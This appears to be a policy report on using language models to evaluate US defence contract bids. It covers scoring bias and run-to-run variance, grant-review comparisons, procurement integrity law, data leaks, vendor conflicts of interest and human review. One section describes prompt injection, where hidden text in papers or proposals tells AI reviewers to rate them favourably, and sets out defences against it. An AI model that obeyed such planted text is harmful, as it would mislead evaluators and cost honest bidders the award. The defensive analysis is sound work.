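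Training can also leave a model with preferences that have nothing to do with the RFP. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés that differed in the candidate's attitude to AI. Most models preferred every other version to the sceptical one, even though the sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when asked for recommendations in several fields.

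In the generator competition, such a model might favour Birch because it calls its fault sensors AI-powered, and mark Alder down for promising that a mechanic will confirm every alarm. If the RFP doesn't mention AI, this preference would be an unstated criterion. The board can catch it in a written finding by asking which criterion the finding addresses, but couldn't detect it from a score alone.

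Uneven treatment occurs when a model credits a feature in one bid and overlooks the same feature in another. Suppose Alder and Birch both have a parts store on the base, but Birch mentions its store only in an annex. A model that reads the bids separately may list the store as a strength only for Alder. The board can find such errors by checking the other bids for each feature it has credited.

Company names can cause uneven treatment too. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rated statements differently depending on the source they were told the statements came from. A famous company or the current contractor might therefore get more credit for the same promise. Having the model evaluate the technical volume again without the names would show whether that had happened, though past performance reviews cannot be anonymous.

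### How model scores compare with experts' scores

Grant review is the closest well-studied comparison to source selection. In both, experts read long proposals for future work and judge them against published criteria, though grants have no binding work statement and price matters less. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) gave 2,267 UK applications to open models that could run in a secure environment. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions, and the team averaged the results. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two reviewers put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

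| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
| Gemma with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One panel member with another | 0.38 |
| Gemma with one panel member | 0.14 |

The model came close to matching an individual reviewer but fell well short of the panel members, who make the final selection. Both comparisons put the model at some disadvantage. Panel members could see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably increased their agreement, and the model had only two sections of each application. If the experts' average is the right answer, a person who used the model to choose between two applications would be right 57 to 61 per cent of the time.

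The model's scores also varied less than the reviewers', with a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a six-point scale, against more than 0.8. A defence board using such a tool might find nearly every bid rated "good". Thelwall and colleagues think models could help find the weakest applications or replace one of the first reviewers, but not the final panel. They cite the Spanish funder La Caixa, which already uses models to identify applications unlikely to succeed and has people check the rejections.

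Results from other tests on proposals range from similar to much more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used Swedish medical grant applications from the 1990s. Its best correlation with expert scores was 0.33, about 56 per cent of the correlation between reviewers. That result came from titles and summaries alone, and the correlation fell to 0.24 with the full text. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) used models to compare pairs of proposals for time at a physics facility. Thelwall and colleagues put that study's correlations with expert rankings between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

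The models in the British and Swedish tests were far from the best available even in early 2026. Norman and colleagues also used 350 questions with objectively correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered 67 per cent correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, answered about 96 per cent correctly. Current models should usually get the factual parts of a proposal evaluation right, such as whether Alder has fourteen mechanics under contract, but there is no objectively correct answer to whether its staffing plan is worth paying more for.

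Karp and colleagues also tested judgement, and models did much worse than on factual questions. Three models each wrote a ruling for the Polish chamber's qualifying exam, and GPT-4o graded the rulings using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Author of the ruling | Official committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

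The committee gave all three rulings zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28 points. The committee may have been harsher because it knew that AI had written the rulings, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But harshness alone is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement. Committee members noticed that the rulings looked professional until they read them closely, and professional bid writers can produce proposals like that too.

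### How chance can reverse a ranking

Even a model with no bias can put two close bids in the wrong order, because its scores vary from run to run. Suppose Birch's technical proposal deserves 82 points out of 100 and Alder's deserves 80. The model's scores are right on average, but each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, which is about twice the real gap of 2 points. If the variation follows a bell curve and the runs are independent, a model that scores each proposal once will rank Alder ahead about 32 per cent of the time.

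Averaging nine runs for each proposal reduces the chance of ranking the two proposals in the wrong order to about 8 per cent. Each average has a standard deviation of 3/√9, or 1, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Now suppose the model also gives Alder 3 extra points on every run because AI wrote its proposal. The average scores would then be 83 for Alder and 82 for Birch.

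| Runs averaged for each bid | Alder wrongly ahead, no bias | Alder wrongly ahead, 3-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 59% |
| 9 | 8% | 76% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 99% |

Repeating the runs does not remove the bias, and it makes the wrong answer more certain. It would also make the result look more reliable to anyone who saw only the scores.

Real models vary enough for this to matter. In Yagubyan's experiment, each model made the same comparison fifty times, and on average 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed about eleven runs to match the fifty-run result 95 per cent of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark that ranks models for public-sector work, found that its AI judge's scores varied by about as much as the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking. It recommends reading the results as broad tiers. A board could likewise treat close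 scores as equal and look for a difference in the proposals themselves.

### Consistency and correctness

The Army hopes its planned source selection tools will treat bidders more consistently than tired or inexperienced evaluators do. Human inconsistency is a problem. The reviewers in the UK grant study barely agreed, and Thelwall and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 4,000 social science proposals with a correlation of about 0.2. A model applies the same instructions to every proposal, from first to last, and can attach a page reference to every finding, which hurried evaluators may not do.

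Models also usually reach the same verdict when they repeat a judgement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a 2026 paper on AI grading, a language model repeated 82 judgements and reached the same verdict in 71. Lukassen and colleagues describe the judges in their test as mostly consistent, and the typed decision models as more consistent than the 2026 language models.

A model's overall scores can be stable even when its results in the closest cases are not. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the same test again. The total score moved by only about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21 per cent of the prompts. It changed on 43 per cent of the prompts that had been exact ties, but on only about 5 per cent of those where one answer was clearly better. A vendor could truthfully report a stable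 average for a tool that often gives different results when it evaluates the same close bids again, and a single finding is most likely to decide the award when bids are close.

The model's instructions also affect the outcomes. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the total hardly changed, but 27 per cent of the outcomes differed from those in the original setup, more than repetition alone would explain. An office should therefore settle the instructions and the number of runs before it opens the bids. Otherwise, an evaluator who dislikes a result could reword the instructions until she gets one she prefers, perhaps without realising that she is choosing the winner.

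Perfectly consistent findings can still be wrong. A judge that always chose the first answer, for example, would give the same result every time. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability but was 12.5 points from neutral when tested for bias toward answers in a particular position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

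An error can also be unfair even when the model makes it on every bid. Suppose the model misreads the RFP's 24-hour repair limit as three working days. It would pass both Alder and Birch, though only Birch had paid for enough mechanics to meet the 24-hour limit. Birch would lose the advantage that its higher price was meant to buy.

Disagreement between people, by contrast, can be useful. If an electrician and a logistics officer rate a staffing plan differently, each may have noticed something the other missed, and the board can discuss it. Running one model repeatedly does not add a second kind of expertise, and the five AI personas in the grant experiment found no more defects than a single reading. Adding a second model may not help much either. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts caused errors in both language models and typed decision models, so agreement between two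 tools is weaker evidence than it seems.

A page reference lets an evaluator confirm that Alder still has six mechanics to hire, but it doesn't show why that should count as a weakness rather than a significant weakness. The model's written explanation may not describe how it reached the rating, so the board has to supply the reasoning from the RFP and its knowledge of the work.

The argument that a model improves consistency is therefore strongest when the model compares findings that evaluators have already written. It could flag that the board gave Alder a strength for its parts store but gave Birch nothing for a similar one. If the flag is wrong, someone loses a few minutes checking it. If the model misses a discrepancy, the board is no worse off than without the tool, provided that nobody treats the absence of a flag as proof that the findings are consistent.

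## Protecting bids from leaks, conflicts of interest and manipulation

To search a proposal or compare an evaluation board's findings, a language model needs access to the bids, which are among the most sensitive documents a company writes. In the generator competition, Alder's bid would show what it pays its mechanics, what it adds for overhead, and how it keeps parts in stock for three makes of engine. If Birch saw those figures before submitting its final price, it could work out how far to cut its own price.

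### What the law protects

The Procurement Integrity Act protects what bidders submit and what officials write about it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, bidders' protected information includes cost or pricing data, indirect costs and labour rates that are not already public. Manufacturing methods and other material qualify only if the company has marked them. These markings are usually at the top or bottom of a page, so software that splits a proposal into searchable passages can separate them from the text. An evaluator might then copy a passage into an email without realising that the company had restricted it.

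The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Obtaining and Disclosing Certain Information* covers the government's price evaluations, rankings of bids and evaluation boards' reports. A model's draft list of Alder's weaknesses is probably covered too, even if the evaluator thinks of it as rough notes, so it should carry the same warning label as the board's report.

The U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* title bars officials from knowingly disclosing any of this information before the government awards the contract. The ban also covers anyone who acts for or advises the government on the purchase and gets access through that role, which could include a software company's engineers. A person who trades the information for something of value, or discloses it to give someone a competitive advantage, can go to prison for up to five years under the U.S. Code's *Penalties and administrative actions*. The Attorney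 General can also bring a civil case.

The criminal penalty would rarely apply to an evaluator who pastes a bid into a public chatbot to save time, because the evaluator is not selling it. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Disclosure, protection, and marking of contractor bid or proposal information* (2026) forbids disclosure to anyone whom the agency head or contracting officer has not authorised, even if the evaluator meant no harm. Neither the Act's ban nor this rule mentions AI, so people could dispute whether a company has received a bid if its computers process the text and no employee reads it. A contracting officer can avoid that dispute by authorising the system in writing before bids arrive, and naming the company that runs it and the people who may use it.

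Under the U.S. Army's *Documentation Requirements*, staff are also to mark and safeguard source selection documents under the rules for controlled unclassified information, and they can manage the documents in a secure web tool called ASSIST. The Navy chose GenAI.mil for AI work with such information and told all its commands in January 2026 to move to the platform by April 30, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026).

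These handling rules govern which systems may hold a bid, while the Procurement Integrity Act limits who may see it. An office can follow the handling rules and still violate the Act. For example, GenAI.mil may hold an unclassified proposal, but its users include contractor staff, some of whom could work for a competitor.

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cyber defence agency CISA, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026). The uploads set off several automated security warnings. CISA blocked ChatGPT for its staff but had given him a temporary exception (Coyer, *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*). Senator Charles Grassley demanded a list of the documents and asked whether anyone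 had tried to get OpenAI to remove them (Grassley, 2026). An office that blocks public chatbots should therefore control who can grant exceptions, and allow none for anyone handling bids.

A leak can hurt the company that receives it as well as the one whose secrets get out. The law firm Pillsbury describes a case in which the Marine Corps accidentally sent source selection information to Marathon, which already held the contract. Marathon mishandled the information, the Marine Corps disqualified the company, and the Court of Federal Claims upheld the decision. If an AI tool shows a bidder's employee a competitor's price, the employee's safest course is to stop reading, keep the price from colleagues and tell the contracting officer.

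Courts may also decline to examine a suspected leak. In March 2026 the same court rejected a protest from United Defense, which alleged that the Army had failed to investigate whether the winner of an intelligence contract had received proprietary information. The Army had already found United Defense's proposal technically unacceptable, so the company could not have won anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Intelligence Contract Protest Rejected for a Lack of Harm* (2026).

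### Where a bid can escape

| Route | What could happen | Defence | Limit of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | An employee or intruder reads stored proposals | Use an authorised system, encrypt the files and restrict staff access | Engineers may still need access to fix faults |
| Logs | Copies of questions and answers survive in records kept for billing or repairs | Find out what each log contains, who can read it and when the vendor deletes it | Early deletion can destroy evidence that the agency needs in a protest |
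| Shared workspaces | Someone outside the board opens a folder or custom agent that holds the bid | Set up a separate workspace for each purchase, open only to named people | People keep their access after they change jobs |
| Later training | A developer trains a model on the bid, and the model reproduces part of it | Ban training in the contract | The office can't easily check, and deleting the file does not undo the training |
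| Another user's search | A search tool indexes the bid and returns a passage to an outsider | Make the tool check each user's permission before it retrieves anything | Summaries and notes copied elsewhere may lose the restriction |

The last route is easy to test. Before bids arrive, the office can load a dummy proposal from an invented company and ask people outside the board to search for the company's name. If they can find the dummy proposal, they could also find real bid data such as Alder's labour rates.

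Whether a vendor can train on or store agency data depends more on its contract. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to permanently bar vendors from using non-public government data or the model's outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors should keep agency data only when they reasonably need it to do the work.

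These instructions, in memorandum M-25-22, have several gaps. They cover contracts whose solicitations were issued from the end of September 2025 onwards, and older contracts only once the agency renews or extends them. They exclude national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The wording on training also seems to leave out models available only to the government. If a vendor trained such a model on bids submitted to one Army office, the model could repeat them to another office's support contractor.

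The General Services Administration's clause for language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026, is stricter. Vendors may not use government data to train or improve any model unless the contract expressly allows it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must keep the data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and report security incidents within 72 hours. The clause applies to that agency's contracts, so a defence office that buys elsewhere has to negotiate similar terms.

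The final version of the clause also excludes metadata and logs from its definition of a model's outputs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A log of times and user names reveals little, but one that keeps the answers themselves could contain Alder's price, and the vendor might argue that the clause doesn't protect it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause separately defines information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works. That definition might cover some logs, but an office would do better to name logs in the contract.

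Some offices may have a support contractor run the model. Defence contractors that put protected defence information in an outside cloud service must already choose one with security equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a federal standard for cloud services (Akin, *Proposed Rule on CUI and CUI Incident Reporting Would Create New Requirements*). But in July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification programme (McDermott, *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down*, 2026). That phase would have introduced third-party certification for contractors that handle controlled information. For now, the contracting officer can't rely on every contractor having third-party certification and should ask for other evidence of security.

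### When the vendor has a stake in the award

A secure system can still belong to a company with an interest in who wins. Google, for example, supplies Gemini to GenAI.mil and also competes for the Defense Department's cloud computing work. Federal rules call this an organisational conflict of interest. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists three categories that have emerged from decisions interpreting FAR subpart 9.5, and each could arise with an AI vendor:

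- **Unequal access to information.** The vendor's staff can see competitors' prices through the tool, and the vendor later bids against them.
- **Impaired objectivity.** The tool helps evaluate a bid from the vendor, its parent company or one of its customers.
- **Biased ground rules.** The tool drafts a requirement that the vendor's own product happens to meet best.

GovSignals already works for both buyers and bidders, advertising "One platform, two sides of the table". Its AI agents draft government documents, from the market research report to the source selection decision, as well as companies' proposals and their decisions on whether to bid.

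GovSignals also operates the official portal for SOF RACER, a consortium through which US Special Operations Command can seek new technology. Members submit short solution briefs instead of full proposals. GovSignals (2026) announced the portal and invited companies to an August session that covered, among other topics, how to write a brief that passes the first round of screening. Such sessions help newcomers understand the process, and anyone could register for this one. But a losing company that had not paid for GovSignals' writing tool would reasonably want to know whether the command had judged the briefs with the matching evaluation tool.

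GovSignals promises to store each organisation's data separately and never train models on it. If it keeps that promise, a bidder's prices should not reach a competitor through the platform. The promise does not address impaired objectivity, because a company that earns money from bidders has a reason to want its customers to win. An evaluation tool could also unintentionally favour proposals written with the same company's writing tool, since there is evidence that models sometimes favour machine-written text.

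A vendor's interests can change after an office has checked them. In a deal announced in late 2025, BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage, an AI platform with more than 100,000 users across 16,000 government teams, for $250 million in cash (*BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*). BigBear.ai is itself a federal contractor that earns money from Army programmes (Virginia Business, 2025). An office that had cleared Ask Sage as an independent company would have needed to repeat its check.

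The existing rules work best when the government hires people to advise it. Under USSOCOM's *Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses*, support contractors who help with a source selection must sign nondisclosure and conflict-of-interest statements. The solicitation lists their companies, and bidders consent to these contractors seeing their proposals when they submit them. If an evaluation board uses a model under a general software licence, nobody at the vendor is formally an adviser, and the board may not think to ask for signed statements, list the vendor in the solicitation or get bidders' consent. If another company made the underlying model, that company may have no contract with the government at all.

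A proposal that Congress had called for, published in the Federal Register (2025), would have moved the conflict-of-interest rules into a new FAR subpart. According to Fox Rothschild, it would also have added definitions of the three categories of conflict. The overhaul of FAR Part 3 left those changes out, and the FAR Council plans to issue a policy later.

An office can act without waiting for that policy. It can ask the vendor to name any bidders among its owners, affiliates and paying customers, ask again when the bids arrive, and list the vendor in the solicitation so that bidders can object early. If the vendor has ties to a bidder, it is simplest to evaluate the bids without the vendor's tool. That is harder if the vendor made the model that most tools use, because a bidder may also have built its product on that model. A company such as Google could then profit from an award without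 bidding. Keeping the vendor's staff away from the bids would protect bid prices, but it would not remove any bias in the model. The office could test for bias by swapping the company and product names in old proposals and comparing the results.

### Text that steers the model

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat a document as material to analyse, but models don't always keep the two apart. If a model takes text in a proposal as an instruction, that text can change what it reports about the bid. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An unusually favourable summary might be the only sign the evaluator sees.

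The best-known cases come from academic publishing, where reviewers have used models to assess papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions. Some of the instructions were to give only a positive review. A few authors said they had meant to catch reviewers who were using AI against the rules.

Experiments suggest that such text can work. Rui Ye and colleagues reported in the 2024 paper *Are We There Yet?* that inserting it raised models' ratings and made their reviews agree less with human ones. In their simulation, manipulating 5 per cent of the reviews pushed 12 per cent of the papers out of the top 30 per cent. The equivalent in a source selection would be honest bidders losing to a competitor that cheated.

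*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Janis Keuper, 2025) used 1,000 AI reviews and found that simple attacks could raise acceptance to 100 per cent. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95 per cent of papers without any attack, which left little room for an increase. This high baseline is at least as worrying for a contracting office, because a reviewer that approves almost everything is of little use even when no bidder tries to manipulate it.

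Newer models resist these attacks better, and a bidder has more to lose than an academic, since a company caught doing this could lose the competition and be excluded from future government work. But a company that isn't caught could win a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so an office should not assume that nobody will try.

A contracting office can start by checking that the text the software extracts from each file matches what a person sees on the page. This catches hidden instructions to the model but not visible ones. Giving the model one proposal at a time prevents text in one bid from influencing what the model reports about another. The tool should also be unable to send messages or open other files, because an instruction planted in a proposal could otherwise cause a leak. These steps don't protect the findings on the manipulated bid itself, so an evaluator has to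 read the relevant volume before looking at the model's output.

The solicitation can also forbid text addressed to evaluation software and state the penalty. Officials would need to apply that rule with some care, because a company bidding to protect Army networks might quote an attack on an AI model to show that it can stop one, and a rigid filter would reject its proposal.

### Bids written by AI, and for AI

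Most ways that bidders adapt their proposals to AI are lawful. A bidder that expects a model to read its proposal may copy the RFP's headings, answer each criterion in its own paragraph and include a table showing where every requirement is met. Human evaluators have asked for the same things for years. A sensible rule would let bidders describe their offer in a way that software can follow, but prohibit them from telling the software what to conclude.

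A bidder could mislead a model without breaking the law. Ye and colleagues found that when authors disclosed limitations in their papers, the models' criticisms matched those disclosures 4.5 times as closely as human reviewers' did. Alder could likewise disclose that its parts store closes on public holidays, and a model might list that as the weakness and miss that Alder still has to hire six mechanics. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down their own concerns before they read the company's account of its risks.

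Bidders now use AI to write proposals too, and they remain responsible for what it produces. National Law Review warns that an inaccurate statement, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, can lead to a protest or to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. It also advises companies to keep procurement-sensitive information out of tools that might compromise it, since a bidder's prices can leak from the bidder as well as from the government.

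The Commerce Department (2026) has suggested wording that would require bidders to disclose whether they used AI to prepare any part of a proposal, including the pricing, and to identify the tools. A company that broke the rules could be excluded from the competition. The department also advises agencies to state whether they may run AI detection software. Disclosure may help an agency investigate an invented reference, but it will do little to separate good bids from bad ones once nearly every bidder reports using AI. Detection software is a poor basis for rejecting a bid because it can mistake plain human prose for a machine's, and formulaic proposal writing is easily misidentified.

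Good writing in a proposal no longer reveals much about the company. A clear plan used to be some evidence that a company understood the work, since a weak company would struggle to write one. *Navigating the AI Era of Competitive US GovCon*, a trade article for bidders from Winning the Business, reports rising concern that AI makes proposals look and sound the same.

Suppose half the bidders can do the work. Without AI, 80 per cent of the capable companies and 30 per cent of the others submit a clear plan. The chance that a clear plan comes from a capable company is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent. If AI raises those shares to 95 and 90 per cent, the chance falls to 51 per cent, and a clear plan barely helps evaluators identify capable companies. These figures are invented, but clear plans become less useful as evidence whenever AI helps weak bidders more than strong ones.

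AI writing also helps capable companies explain their plans. In the same example, the share of them that submit an unclear plan falls from 20 to 5 per cent. A small firm that repairs generators well but can't afford professional bid writers has a better chance of getting a fair reading. Banning AI writing would remove this benefit, and would probably catch mainly the companies that were honest about using it.

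A better response is to ask for evidence that a company can't produce just by writing well. The Army could request signed commitments from the fourteen mechanics, call earlier customers, or have bidders repair a faulty generator while evaluators watch. It could also write the winner's main promises into the contract, so that failing to deliver a promised two-hour response would be a breach. That deters exaggeration only if someone checks when the mechanics arrive. Demonstrations take time and cost small companies more, and a bidder can forge a signed commitment.

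Winning the Business also reports more calls for oral presentations, in which companies explain their plans in person. Evaluators could ask Alder's proposed site manager what she would do if two generators failed on the same night. A company can rehearse with AI, and a confident speaker may impress the board more than a better mechanic would. The presentation is most useful if the person answering will run the job and every bidder faces questions of similar difficulty.

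## Making human review count

Officials usually answer worries about AI errors by saying that a person stays in the loop. They said this about Acqbot in 2023, and Special Operations Command made much the same promise in its notice. But a person is in the loop whether an evaluator reads Alder's staffing plan and rewrites half of the model's findings or just clicks "accept" two hundred times in a morning. George Mason University warns that if human participation becomes "largely procedural", critics may argue that the agency has handed its judgement to the software.

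### What a reviewer has to know, do and record

To check a finding that Alder is short of mechanics, an evaluator has to know what the RFP asks for, what the proposal contains, and enough about generator maintenance to judge whether a gap matters. She also has to know that a model wrote the finding, because a tired colleague might misread page 31, but a model is much more likely to invent what is on it.

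Jewell suggests that contracting professionals ask whether an AI tool's output is what they expected, what is missing and what is inaccurate. The second question is the hardest to answer, and an evaluator can answer the first only if she has read enough of the proposal to know what to expect.

The reviewer has to open the cited page, compare it with the evaluation criterion, and decide how much the point matters. She needs enough time to do this and the authority to reject a draft without asking permission.

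The record should show the model's wording, whether the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected it, which page the reviewer read, and the reason in the reviewer's own words. If 2 per cent of a model's findings are unsupported, the chance that a batch of 200 contains none is less than 2 per cent, so a manager who sees batch after batch without a rejection should suspect that nobody is checking.

In January 2026 the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army had not explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it, according to Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*. An agency could lose a case the same way if an evaluator approves a model's finding without writing down why.

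### How a false finding collects signatures

Take the false finding that Alder still has to hire six mechanics, which cites page 31 even though that page names all fourteen.

| Person | What she sees | What she may assume | What would catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A finding with a page number | The tool took it from that page | Opening page 31 |
| Rest of the board | A finding under a colleague's name | The colleague read page 31 | Asking her to show them the passage |
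| Contracting officer and lawyers | A report whose findings match its ratings | The board checked its facts | Comparing a sample of findings with the proposals |
| Selection authority | A report the whole board adopted | Several people examined the finding | Opening the pages behind the findings that decide the award |

These assumptions are reasonable, because boards divide the work so that not everyone has to read everything. That was safer when evaluators wrote their own findings, since they could hardly write about a staffing plan without looking at it. With a drafting tool, a finding can reach the selection authority before anyone has read the proposal page it describes. TRAX alleges that this happened at White Sands. According to Defense One (2026), its lawsuit also claims that the Army's records don't show whether a person or an AI tool produced the strengths credited to the winner.

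The selection authority is legally responsible for the choice, which must represent her independent judgement, and the contracting officer is legally responsible for the contract she signs. The agency has to defend both. A protester in the Court of Federal Claims sues the United States, not the evaluator. If the protester wins, the agency usually evaluates the bids again or makes a new decision. The evaluator's managers can discipline her, but she isn't liable to the losing bidder. The model cannot bear legal responsibility, and its vendor is responsible only for what its contract with the government covers.

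When a finding is wrong, an agency may be unable to say who should have caught the mistake. To avoid this, it can name one evaluator for each finding and agree that her initials mean she opened the proposal page it cites. The selection authority can't repeat that work for 200 findings, but she can do it for the ones her tradeoff depends on. If ten findings explain why she would pay $1.4 million more for Birch, she can read the pages behind them in an hour or two.

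### What happens when people check AI advice

People who work with automated advice sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes overlook problems the system did not flag. Researchers have measured the first mistake much more often than the second.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a task that resembles bid evaluation. They had 228 evaluators make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Those with AI were 19 per cent more likely to decide as the model recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, but adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation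 without improving their decisions.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later version of the research, is less favourable to explanations. It reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators who saw reasons were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong, and they turned down more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. This is a problem for contracting offices, which want a written reason for every finding because of protest law. A model that supplies those reasons helps document the decision but makes evaluators less likely to question the findings.

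Training people about AI does not solve the problem either. For the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations available to half the physicians. That group scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the other, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Nobody had to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

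Other evidence is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In a cardiology trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. When cardiologists supervised the model, they caught most of its hallucinations, and the two together made fewer errors overall.

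Those figures include only the hallucinations that someone noticed. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's test in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 per cent of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that result, and its software may have flagged harmless wording. But when an office asks evaluators whether they caught the model's mistakes, they likewise can't report the ones they missed.

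The best recent military evidence comes from an aircraft-recognition experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In it, 236 West Point cadets decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. In trials where people could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. Among only those trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

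Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. That is a good sign for military staff, though the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. The task also took seconds and had one right answer, whereas evaluating a staffing plan takes hours. People defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

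### Four ways to arrange the review

The cadets all answered before they saw any advice, and a board can work in the same order, with each evaluator reading the proposal and writing down her main findings before opening the model's list. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38.

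Time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. A board that keeps both lists can at least see each reversal and ask the evaluator to explain it. The office gets a more thorough evaluation but saves little time, because evaluators do most of the writing themselves.

Tracing each finding to a page saves more time, but it catches some errors well and others badly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers compare supposedly AI-extracted emissions figures with tables from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The middle column gives the share that the workers caught, and the right-hand column gives a similar error in a bid evaluation.

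| Planted error | Caught | Similar error in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | The finding gives 41 mechanics instead of 14 |
| Real figure from the wrong cell of the table | 77% | The finding gives the staffing for a different base |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | The finding marks Alder down for something the RFP does not require |

An evaluator who only opens the page will usually catch the first two errors, but to catch the third she needs the RFP's wording beside the finding. The software should therefore show the quoted passage and the criterion together, and leave out the model's argument. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify. A quotation makes verification easier than a paragraph of reasoning does.

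Beck and colleagues also found that workers corrected fewer errors when they had to type in the right figure after marking one wrong. An evaluation tool that lets reviewers accept a finding with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it would discourage rejections in the same way. The tool should require a sentence for either choice. In the study, a bonus for accuracy made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which is a reason to have at least one sceptic on the board.

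A second reader helps most if she tends to miss different things from the first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. So a second model may be good at finding false statements and still miss a strength that the first model left out. Litvak did not count false alarms, and several models together could produce enough of them to use up the time saved. If the second reader is a person, she should not see the first reader's verdict, or she may assume it is sound.

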